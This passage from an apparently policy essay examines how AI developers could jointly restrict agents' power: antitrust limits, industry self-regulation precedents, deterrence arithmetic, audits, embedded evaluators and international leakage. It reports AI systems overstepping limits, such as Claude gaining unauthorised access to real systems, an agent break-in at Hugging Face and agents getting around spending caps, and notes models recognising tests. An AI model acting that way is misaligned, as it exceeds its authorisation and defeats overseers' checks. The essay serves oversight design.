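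The industry's insurer also took the grades into account. A financial incentive like this can make companies keep an agreement when embarrassment doesn't. Suppose a badge for restricted agents adds $10 million to a developer's annual earnings. A developer that cheats and loses the badge earns $110 million, more than the $95 million it would earn by complying. If expulsion also raises its insurance premiums by $20 million, it earns $90 million, so cheating is less profitable than complying, provided inspectors are certain to catch it.

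Even this system failed at Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania, where INPO had criticised the management for years without much effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then condemned the company's management in a letter to its leaders, and its two top executives left the following year. Rees concluded that INPO's influence depended heavily on the regulator behind it.

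American nuclear plants became more reliable during the 1980s, but the regulator was tightening its own rules at the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

Like the utilities, AI developers are exposed to one another's mistakes. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face led to demands for regulation of all of them. But in the 1980s most utilities were local monopolies that could pass approved costs on to customers. A utility that spent more on training its operators lost no business to the utility in the next state, so INPO had no competitive penalty to overcome. Its inspectors could also share what they learned. If Google's engineers inspected OpenAI's agents, they would see designs that Google could copy, and Google could use a bad grade for OpenAI to win customers. An AI version of INPO would need inspectors who don't work for a competitor.

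### The carmakers' agreement

Cooperation among rivals can also hold back the safety measure it is supposed to spread. In the 1950s, after scientists linked Los Angeles smog to car exhaust, American carmakers began working together on the problem through their trade association. In 1955 they agreed to share patents on pollution controls with each other for free. This looked generous, because any company's invention could go into every car.

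In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the association and the four largest American carmakers. It alleged that they had agreed not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls, and that no company would announce or install a device before the others. According to the department, they had also agreed in 1964 to tell California that they couldn't install exhaust controls before the 1967 model year, although they could have done so for 1966.

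California's law required controls on new cars once the state had approved at least two suitable devices. In June 1964 the state approved four, all from independent manufacturers, which triggered the requirement for 1966 models. The carmakers then met that deadline with their own equipment.

The companies settled in 1969 without admitting the charges, so no court decided whether they were true. The settlement barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls and made them license their existing patents to anyone free of charge.

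If the allegations were right, the agreement removed the competitive penalty by ensuring that no carmaker installed the equipment early, so none had to sell a more expensive car than its rivals. It also removed whatever a company might have gained by being first, which is the reward that Amodei's race to the top depends on.

An AI agreement should therefore set a minimum and leave every company free to go further or move sooner. For example, developers could each promise to provide expiring passwords by March, but they should not agree to hold off advertising them until every developer is ready. Each developer should also remain free to tell regulators what it can do. California had to learn from outside suppliers what, according to the government, the carmakers' engineers already knew.

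### What antitrust law forbids

The main American law is section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds, such as price-fixing, are illegal per se, which means courts condemn them without considering any justification. An agreement to limit output is usually illegal per se, and Felstead thinks a court might treat an agreed pause in AI development the same way, because the companies would be promising not to make or sell something.

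He applies this to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers stop work on similar models. The legal risk is small if each company decides for itself whether to stop, and greatest if the companies formally agree to stop. It falls in between if each company signs a separate contract with a shared auditor that runs the tests and triggers the pauses.

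A safety motive may not protect an agreement among developers from antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to discuss prices until a client had chosen an engineer, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978 as "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead acknowledges that judges might be more lenient with AI, since the harm could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders. But companies would still risk years of litigation and damages of three times the loss, and state attorneys general can sue even when the federal authorities choose not to.

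An agreement to restrict agents' power is probably easier to defend than an agreement to pause, because developers would keep selling agents and releasing new models, and a limit on what an agent may keep resembles an ordinary product standard. Courts tend to accept such standards when companies remain free to sell products that don't meet them. But a developer with that freedom can sell unrestricted agents and take its rivals' customers. To remove the competitive penalty, the agreement has to forbid those sales, which makes it much more vulnerable in court. Felstead finds the same conflict in agreements to pause, where the commitments, checks and penalties that would make a pause work also prove that an agreement exists.

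The benefit must also be one that antitrust law recognises. Developers could argue that expiring passwords make the product better for buyers. A ban on copying would be harder to defend, because a court following the engineers' case might refuse to weigh the safety of strangers against customers' loss of choice. The agreements easiest to defend may therefore be those on restrictions that customers would have paid for anyway.

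Four people who pay for AI services have already sued over the proposed slowdown. On 12 September, Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each responded favourably in public to Amodei's essay. Six days later, the subscribers sued the four companies in California (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). They say that these exchanges amounted to an illegal agreement and that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. They also cite the statement AI company employees signed in July (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

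The plaintiffs may struggle to show that a few public replies were an agreement, or that anyone slowed down because of them. They accept that each company may slow down on its own and that all of them may ask the government for rules, but they object to a joint decision. A developer that wants to avoid such a suit would do better to promise to restrict its agents whatever its competitors do than to promise to restrict them only if its competitors do the same, but only the conditional promise protects it from the competitive penalty.

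### Routes to permission

Developers could take the restriction to a standards body, as one antitrust expert suggested in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of specialists. The body would invite customers, security researchers and small companies to help write the standard, and each developer would decide separately whether to follow it. A 2004 federal law requires courts to judge a standards body's work under the rule of reason, and limits the body's liability to single damages if it has notified the authorities. The law protects the body but not the companies on its committees.

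Companies have also misused standards bodies. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association was about to vote on allowing plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Makers of steel pipe recruited 230 people to join the association and attend the meeting, and the proposal lost 394 to 390. A maker of plastic pipe sued one of the steel companies and won, and the Supreme Court upheld the result in 1988. A body that writes rules for AI agents should limit how many votes any one industry can cast.

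A second option is to ask the authorities in advance. The Justice Department can issue a business review letter, which states whether it currently intends to challenge a plan, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can give an advisory opinion. Most of the specialists who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed a special exemption, but many wanted such guidance. One asked for prompt answers, and another wished for more confidence in today's agencies. A quick reply is possible, since in 2020 the two agencies promised to answer requests about the Covid pandemic within seven days of receiving the necessary information. But a favourable letter doesn't stop customers or states from suing.

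Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, thinks existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than participants in the debate suggest (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). The Justice Department and the FTC have opened a joint inquiry into new guidelines for collaboration between competitors. Felstead wants those guidelines to explain when a court should weigh a pause under the rule of reason.

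Congress could pass an antitrust exemption, as it did in 2015 for companies that exchange warnings about cyberattacks. Amodei wrote in September that some of the coordination he wants is "legally challenging, and will require government support". He asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", and said officials needn't take part in those conversations. Such a waiver would let developers compare approval screens and tell each other how an agent got around a spending cap, but as worded it would not clearly protect a promise to stop selling agents that lack those controls.

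Altman replied that the companies needn't wait for an exemption or a law before they start. Senators had already sought an exemption and at one stage secured a narrow one in the annual defence policy bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

The Defense Production Act, which the Pentagon threatened to use against Anthropic, lets the government sponsor a voluntary agreement between competitors and gives those who follow it a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the agreement's purpose. The government used this provision in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. Such an agreement would suit a power restriction better than a waiver for private talks, because officials would approve the terms and watch the companies carry them out.

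Finally, the government can order the restriction. Felstead calls a statute the cleanest solution, since a company that obeys a binding law isn't conspiring with its competitors. American courts generally protect companies that lobby together for a law, so developers could jointly draft a power restriction and ask Congress to enact it, as long as they didn't use the draft as a private agreement in the meantime.

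### What officials have said

American officials have been unsympathetic to an exemption. On 15 September the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption together. He feared that regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption let existing ones cooperate. Godoy (2026) reports in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that he was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic.

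Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration has since dismissed the companies' request for a broad exemption as "moat-digging". The Justice Department's acting antitrust chief had already warned AI companies in April about sharing information and collaborating, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a senior American official wanted to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. Speaking the same day, the European Union's antitrust chief was more inclined to see competition as protection against AI's risks.

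Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, given what the Justice Department alleged about the carmakers. It applies more strongly to a private deal on how fast to develop AI than to a published standard that any start-up can meet. To address it, a developer could ask for review of one clause, such as the 24-hour limit on passwords, and leave prices, release dates and research plans out of the discussion.

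### The agreements on offer

Four texts show what AI companies have been willing to sign or propose. In May 2024, companies at a summit in Seoul signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed in September 2026, and the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. OpenAI proposed its shared limits on 30 November.

| | Who signed | What they promised | Who checks | Penalty for breaking it |
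|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | 16 companies at first and 20 later, from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East | To publish a safety framework, and not to develop or release a model whose risks they can't keep below their own thresholds | Anyone who reads what the companies publish | None |
| White House Accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee | The auditor, who reports to the company's own board | None |
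| Paris Call | Ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and six countries | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents | Outside testers, where a company uses them | None reported |
| OpenAI's proposal | Nobody, as it is only a proposal | To pass each shared limit on capability only with sufficient safeguards | Not specified | Not specified |

The Seoul commitments are the easiest to judge because they had a deadline. Signatories were to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. By that March, the evaluation group METR counted 12 companies with published policies, so eight of the 20 signatories had missed the date. Several large companies, including Amazon and Meta, published their first frameworks around the deadline. Setting a public deadline seems to have worked fairly well at getting companies to publish documents,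 because anyone could see who hadn't.

It is much harder to see whether a company follows its framework. The promise not to release a dangerous model also depends on thresholds that each company sets and can revise, so, like the state laws on frameworks, it does not equalise the burden of a restriction.

The White House Accord contains the clause closest to a power restriction. Under this clause, Mascellino reports, companies should ensure that their models don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. That would cover the break-in at Hugging Face, but probably not a purchasing agent that keeps a password its customer gave it, since the agent hasn't broken into anything.

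The six companies already had several of the accord's practices in place, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026). The accord could still improve practices at a signatory that lacked an outside auditor or a board committee, but it too lets each company decide what its controls must achieve.

Trump called the accord "morally" binding. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to Basu. The accord mentions that governments might later turn its measures into law, and it commits the companies to regular meetings on safety standards. Those meetings could produce a common power restriction, but they also bring competitors together to discuss their products. A president's approval of a voluntary accord doesn't prevent customers from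 suing over what the companies decide there.

The Paris Call has no deadlines and no common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Google and Meta signed the White House Accord but not the Paris Call, while Microsoft signed the Paris Call but not the Accord. If either text required anything expensive, its signatories would lose business to companies that had signed only the other. The shared alerts could be the most useful part for power restrictions, because a developer that learns how a rival's agent got around its spending cap can test its own agents for the same fault.

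OpenAI's proposal would require more of developers than the others, since they would have to stop at each limit until they had adequate safeguards. But as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, it does not specify where the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. If the companies settled those details among themselves, they would have the kind of formal agreement that Felstead considers most exposed to antitrust law. OpenAI also suggests perplexity as the measure, and a limit on perplexity would not restrict what an agent may acquire.

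### The case against self-policing

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC until January 2025, rejected the White House Accord within days. She told ABC News that "self-regulation efforts by big tech have been a proven failure", and recalled that social media companies had also asked to police themselves. She wants Congress to legislate, as it did for railways, medicines and nuclear power (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026). Hanley and Rao call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026).

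Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a more specific objection to Amodei's embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires those supervisors' presence and can impose heavy fines. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. If the industry's backers pay them, they depend on the companies they judge. If they earn a fifth of what the engineers at the next desk earn, they will eventually apply for jobs at those companies. He compares the result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before Enron collapsed.

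Responsible Care and Peach Bottom both suggest that promises need a public authority behind them, but they are weaker evidence for rejecting agreements altogether. INPO inspected plants more closely than its members would probably have let a regulator inspect them, and it could start while the government was still revising its rules. Developers could likewise test a power restriction now and give Congress evidence about which clauses work.

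Under present American law, the safest way for developers to adopt a common standard is probably to keep the standard separate from the promise to follow it. A standards body with open membership could publish something like the sample clause. Each developer would then decide alone whether to write it into its contracts and advertise that its agents comply. If an agent kept a password after its task ended, the customer could sue the developer for breach of contract, and the FTC could sue it for deceiving the public. The FTC opened a broad inquiry into possible deception by AI companies in autumn 2026, although Khan doubts it will act without Trump's approval. State attorneys general could bring similar cases under their own consumer laws. None of them could act against a developer that had never made the promise.

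## Checking compliance and setting penalties

A law that applies equally to every developer can still leave honest ones at a disadvantage if violations go undetected. In the two-developer example, if B secretly drops its restriction, A earns only 15, the same as if it had restricted its agents alone with no law in force. Once A suspects that B is cheating, it has as much to gain from cheating as B had.

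To find how large a penalty has to be, let *p* be the chance that inspectors catch a breach and *S* the sanction they then impose. A developer that complies earns 45. One that cheats earns 60 but can expect to pay *p* × *S* on average. Complying pays better when 45 > 60 − *p* × *S*, or

*p* × *S* > 15.

To deter a breach, the chance of detection times the sanction must exceed the gain from it. For a gain of 15, the sanction must be above 60 if inspectors catch a quarter of cheats, but only above 20 if they catch three quarters.

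A sanction above 60 is more than a cheating company earns in the whole year, so one with few other assets would again be judgment proof. Legal caps on fines cause a similar problem. For large developers, the EU AI Act's cap of 3% of turnover can't by itself deter a breach that brings in more profit than that, even if the European Commission catches every breach. Slow inspections raise the sanction needed, because the gain keeps growing. A developer that cheats for three years before an inspection has gained 45, and with a 25% chance of detection the sanction would have to exceed 180.

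Inspectors may also wrongly accuse honest developers. If this happens with probability *q*, an honest developer loses *q* × *S* on average, and the condition becomes (*p* − *q*) × *S* > 15. Inspectors who catch 25% of cheats but also accuse 10% of honest developers would need a sanction above 100, and an honest developer would then lose more than 10 a year on average to false accusations. A good appeals process reduces *q*, which improves deterrence as well as fairness.

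### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The chance of detecting a violation depends partly on who pays the inspector. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. To keep audits honest, the rules limited a firm to three consecutive years at the same plant and let the regulator ban auditors who filed false reports. But plants could buy an audit for less than it cost to measure the pollution, so some auditors presumably weren't measuring it.

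Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator. Over two years they compared 233 randomly chosen plants under new rules with 240 that kept the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000.
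- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant was within the limit. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

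The plants also responded, cutting their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. The regulator already reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, and could have their electricity cut off. In terms of the deterrence condition, the experiment raised *p* and left *S* unchanged.

Auditors faced all the changes at once, so nobody can tell how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, better-paid auditors could still take bribes, and repeat measurements would have less effect if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to get hired. A legislature that copied only the flat fee would have little reason to expect the same result.

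### Volkswagen's software

A manufacturer can deceive even an honest inspector by designing a product that behaves differently during a test. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that had passed the EPA's laboratory tests. In the laboratory, a car's wheels turn on rollers while its steering wheel stays still. Volkswagen's software used signs like this to detect a test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

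Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software fix. California's regulator tested the repaired cars and found that they still polluted too much. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesels. It has since paid more than €30 billion in fines, compensation and other costs, far more than it could have gained from the software. The managers involved must have thought the chance of detection was very small.

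Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions rules probably harmed competitors that obeyed them. In January 2014 Mazda postponed its American diesel car because it could not yet meet the legal limits with the performance it wanted. Its engineers were trying to match Volkswagen, which had not solved the problem either.

An AI developer could cheat by turning on strict spending caps whenever it recognised an inspector's account. Inspectors should therefore buy some agents while posing as ordinary customers, and examine a sample of the agents that businesses already use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that AI models also sometimes recognise tests without being programmed to, so good behaviour in a test can't prove good behaviour at work. Controls outside the model, such as a bank's limit on payments, are easier to check because they don't depend on whether the agent recognises a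 test.

### Boeing's own certifiers

The Federal Aviation Administration lets selected employees of aircraft manufacturers do much of its certification work. These employees know the design better than government engineers do, and the agency doesn't have enough staff to check everything itself. A regulator of frontier AI would have the same reasons to delegate.

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. Airlines wanted an aircraft that their 737 pilots could fly without expensive simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if its pilots needed the training. The MAX had new software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. Boeing had made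 the software more powerful during development, but the FAA officials who decided on pilot training learned of the change only after the first crash.

Boeing and Airbus both needed certificates to sell their planes, so the rule applied equally to both. The competitive pressure reached the people checking compliance instead. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the Boeing employees who answered questions about their certification work said they had perceived undue pressure. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve these employees itself and barred manufacturers from interfering with their work.

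The crashes don't rule out a role for company engineers in inspections, since an AI developer's staff will often be the only people who can explain how an agent got hold of a password. But they should not make the final decision on whether that broke the rule, particularly if a finding against the company would delay a product in which their colleagues have a financial stake.

### Paying for audits and finding breaches

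Somebody has to pay AI auditors. The nonprofit evaluator METR took no money from Anthropic when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September, according to its summary of the work (METR, 2026). But Anthropic could review and edit that summary before METR approved the final version, and an evaluator the developer doesn't pay still depends on the developer for access. Such an evaluator also needs donors, who may not want to fund routine inspections every year.

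The Gujarat arrangement would suit AI better. Five frontier developers could each pay $8 million a year into a fund that the regulator controls. The regulator would spend $32 million on audits and $8 million on a second team to repeat some of them without notice. Assigning auditors at random would be harder, because few organisations can yet assess a frontier model, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. The regulator might have to rotate auditors between developers instead.

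Auditors also need access to complete records, as Anthropic's search for incidents illustrates. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. In August, while gathering material for METR, staff found a set of transcripts that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

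An auditor who had received only the first set could not have known about the fourth case. The law should require each developer to keep an inventory of its logs and let the auditor choose which to read. Random samples work well for common faults. If one purchasing task in 10,000 leaves a working password behind, a random sample of 30,000 tasks has a 95% chance of including at least one example. Such a sample would almost certainly miss four break-ins among hundreds of millions of transcripts, so regulators also need reports from the companies and automated searches of the full logs.

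A developer that expects a heavy fine for reporting its own breach may keep quiet. Suppose a developer gains 15 from cheating, the fine is 80, and inspectors catch a quarter of breaches. A silent offender then expects to pay 20, so a fine of 18 for developers that confess would make confession cheaper than silence. The reduced fine should stay above 15, or developers could cheat and confess every year at a profit. Accidental breaches bring no such gain, so developers that report them promptly can go unpunished. Under a similar programme in American aviation, pilots who quickly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty.

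Employees may know about breaches that no inspector would find. If 30 people know their company has secretly turned off its spending caps, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will is 79%. Colleagues influence one another, so the true figure could be much lower, but protecting whistleblowers is still a cheap way to raise *p*. California's frontier AI law protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks or violations of that law. It might not protect someone who reported that purchasing agents were keeping passwords, unless the company's published framework had promised to prevent this. A power restriction should protect people who report any breach. It could also offer a reward, as American securities law does by paying whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money collected in large cases.

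### Embedded evaluators

An evaluator who works inside the company all year can ask questions that a visiting auditor wouldn't know to ask. Under Amodei's September proposal, embedded evaluators would check that a developer keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training process as well as its finished products. He considers them the key to verifying any agreement on pacing.

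His precedent is banking, where the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal regulator, stations examiners in the largest American banks. They have a legal right to see a bank's records, and the agency can order the bank to stop a dangerous practice. Fees from all the banks it supervises pay for its work, much like the central fund in Gujarat. But examiners can miss what a bank doesn't show them. Dozens of examiners worked inside JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when its traders in London lost $6.2 billion. A Senate investigation found that the bank had omitted important information about the trades from its reports to the regulator.

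Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access in October. Six METR employees have company equipment and desks in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that they can publish their conclusions without an Anthropic veto, but that the company can require them to remove certain sensitive information. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic's criteria for independence exclude evaluators that hold its shares.

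METR's reviews show how much access can matter. Anthropic argued in its August risk report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed that argument for METR in October under older, more restrictive terms. The reviewers relied only on the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it did neither.

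The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and much less because of its safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which nobody outside the company could have concluded from the published report.

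METR had much more access for a second set of reviews in November, which covered the use of AI to speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold in July. The public could see less of the evidence this time, because Anthropic removed most of what the evaluators had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic explained that this material could help other developers move faster. METR could still disclose the removal and describe the kinds of evidence missing.

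A company with close rivals may reasonably worry about revealing evidence to them, but the redactions leave readers to take METR's judgement on trust. A government inspector with a duty of confidentiality could read the redacted evidence without passing it to competitors. The inspector could also repeat part of METR's work, as the engineering colleges did with the auditors' work in Gujarat.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Experienced evaluators often come from the companies they judge. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*,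 Benton (2026) says he left Anthropic for METR because he thinks competition makes every frontier company spend too little on safety.

METR's criticism of Anthropic in October is some evidence that these ties haven't silenced it. The stronger objection is that the evaluators lack authority. Anthropic invited them and can presumably ask them to leave, which a bank can't do to its examiners. Inviting evaluators also carries a competitive penalty, because rivals that keep evaluators out can quote the embarrassing reviews to customers without having any of their own. A statute requiring every frontier developer to admit evaluators would remove that penalty and make it harder to dismiss an evaluator for an unwelcome finding.

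Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are planning audits before anyone has settled what to audit. Scientists have no agreed way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standard safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Her objection applies much less to a power restriction. METR had to judge whether Anthropic's models might have dangerous tendencies that nobody had noticed. An auditor applying the sample clause would mostly check what an agent still controls after a task against the list the customer signed.

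### Licensed private regulators

Even a well-funded regulator may struggle to hire enough people who understand frontier models. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposes a market of private regulators. The government would set the required results, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire one of these regulators and obey its rules. The regulators would compete for clients and could invent their own methods, while the government would check their results and could punish those that fell short.

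Clark and Hadfield's argument for private regulators rests partly on the gap between corporate and government budgets. In 2017 Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $16.5 billion on research and development, while the US National Science Foundation's budget was about $6 billion. A private regulator that charged its clients could offer salaries closer to those of the companies it inspected. It could also develop a cheaper way to test spending caps and sell it in several countries. Clark and Hadfield distinguish this from self-regulation because the government, not the industry, would set the required results.

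But the companies would still choose and pay their own inspectors, as plants did in Gujarat before the experiment, and could look for lenient ones. Clark and Hadfield themselves use credit rating agencies as a warning. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid these agencies to rate mortgage investments and could switch to a more generous one. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

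The government can apply the deterrence condition to the private regulators too. Suppose one has ten clients that each pay it $3 million a year. If lenient inspections attract two more, its revenue rises from $30 million to $36 million. If regulators caught being lenient lose their licences before they collect any fees, the government has to catch more than one in six lenient regulators to make leniency unprofitable. The threat is less convincing if only two or three private regulators exist, because cancelling one licence could leave several developers with nobody to inspect them.

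Clark and Hadfield see more hopeful lessons in the private certification of medical devices, but that system has also had serious failures. A French company, PIP, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while a German certifier approved its quality controls. The certifier announced its visits in advance, which gave PIP time to hide the silicone.

Assigning private regulators to developers at random would remove the incentive to be lenient, but also much of the competition that is supposed to make regulators inventive. The government could instead let developers choose their regulators, and use its own unannounced checks to decide which regulators keep their licences. It might require, for example, that no more than one finished task in 100,000 leaves an agent with access that nobody authorised. Inspectors could identify lenient regulators within a few months by estimating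 that rate from a large sample of each regulator's clients. They could not estimate the risk that an agent seizes computers across the internet in this way, because such a disaster might not happen for years under any of the regulators. Until it did, the lenient ones would look as good as the strict ones and cost their clients less.

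## Foreign developers and international rules

Suppose a country makes its developers restrict their agents, which ends 100 units of unrestricted work. If foreign suppliers then do 30 more units of such work, leakage is 30%, and the rule has reduced unrestricted work by 70 units. Leakage also roughly indicates how much of the competitive penalty remains under a national rule, because the restricted developers have lost those 30 units of business to foreign rivals.

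Leakage is a common term in climate policy for emissions that rise in one country because another has limited its own. Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion reviewed economic models of this effect in 2014 and found that most estimates lay between 5% and 25%. The average was 14%, and it fell to 6% in models where the stricter countries also taxed the carbon in imports. Leakage could be much higher for AI, because steel and cement are expensive to ship, while an AI agent can work for a customer on another continent at almost no extra cost.

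An office manager who dislikes her restricted purchasing agent can rent a foreign one through her browser. She can also download an open-weight model and run it herself, and no later sanction against its developer will affect her copy. But a foreign supplier needs large numbers of advanced chips to serve millions of customers, and only a few companies make those chips. A chip shortage limits how much business can move abroad, although it does little to stop a single agent, which may need only a few chips.

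Leakage also depends on whom the rule binds. Suppose domestic customers bought 80 of the 100 units and foreign customers bought 20. If the law covers only domestic developers and half of all customers switch to foreign suppliers, leakage is 50%. If the law also covers anyone who uses an agent in the country, most domestic customers will comply. If only one in ten of them switched illegally, while half of the foreign customers still switched, leakage would be 8 domestic units plus 10 foreign units, or 18%. Banks, hospitals and other large companies would be especially unlikely to switch, because they are regulated and have a lot to lose.

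Even 30% leakage would be too much if the fear is that one agent will hijack computers across the internet, because a foreign agent can attack domestic computers even if it has no domestic customers.

### Chinese models in American products

American companies already use downloadable foreign models. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, reportedly built its Composer 2 model on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). That investigation began in April with letters to Anysphere and Airbnb, and the delivery company DoorDash received one in July. In the DoorDash letter, the chairmen acknowledge that such models can perform competitively, cost less and allow more customisation, according to the House Select Committee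 on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026).

These reasons are unrelated to escaping a power restriction, but if companies will switch models to save money or to customise them more easily, some would presumably switch to avoid an approval screen.

If a law bound only American developers, an American company could run a Chinese model on its own servers without the restrictions. This is another reason for the law to cover everyone who runs an agent with spending power.

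Foreign developers could also copy the abilities of American systems without the restrictions. One method is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. The House Homeland Security Committee names Moonshot among the companies publicly implicated in large-scale distillation of American systems. The copy may acquire much of the original's skill, but it lacks the spending caps and expiring passwords that the American developer put around its product.

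### The Montreal Protocol

American makers of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer, once feared a national rule for much the same reason. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, while most other countries still allowed them. In 1986 the industry's trade group endorsed international limits because it worried that Congress would go further and bind American companies alone. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol the following year.

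Countries that joined the Montreal Protocol stopped importing CFCs from those that had not, and later stopped exporting to them. They also stopped importing refrigerators and other products that contained CFCs. A non-member could avoid these restrictions by showing that it met the protocol's limits anyway. A manufacturer therefore had little to gain by moving to a country that refused to join, because it would lose most of its export market.

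Under the same approach, participating countries could refuse to admit agents from places without a power restriction unless the developer proved that its agents complied. They could also refuse to export advanced chips to those places, or forbid their cloud companies from running unrestricted agents for anyone. Chip limits would reduce how many customers a foreign developer could serve, but they would also encourage its government to build a domestic chip industry.

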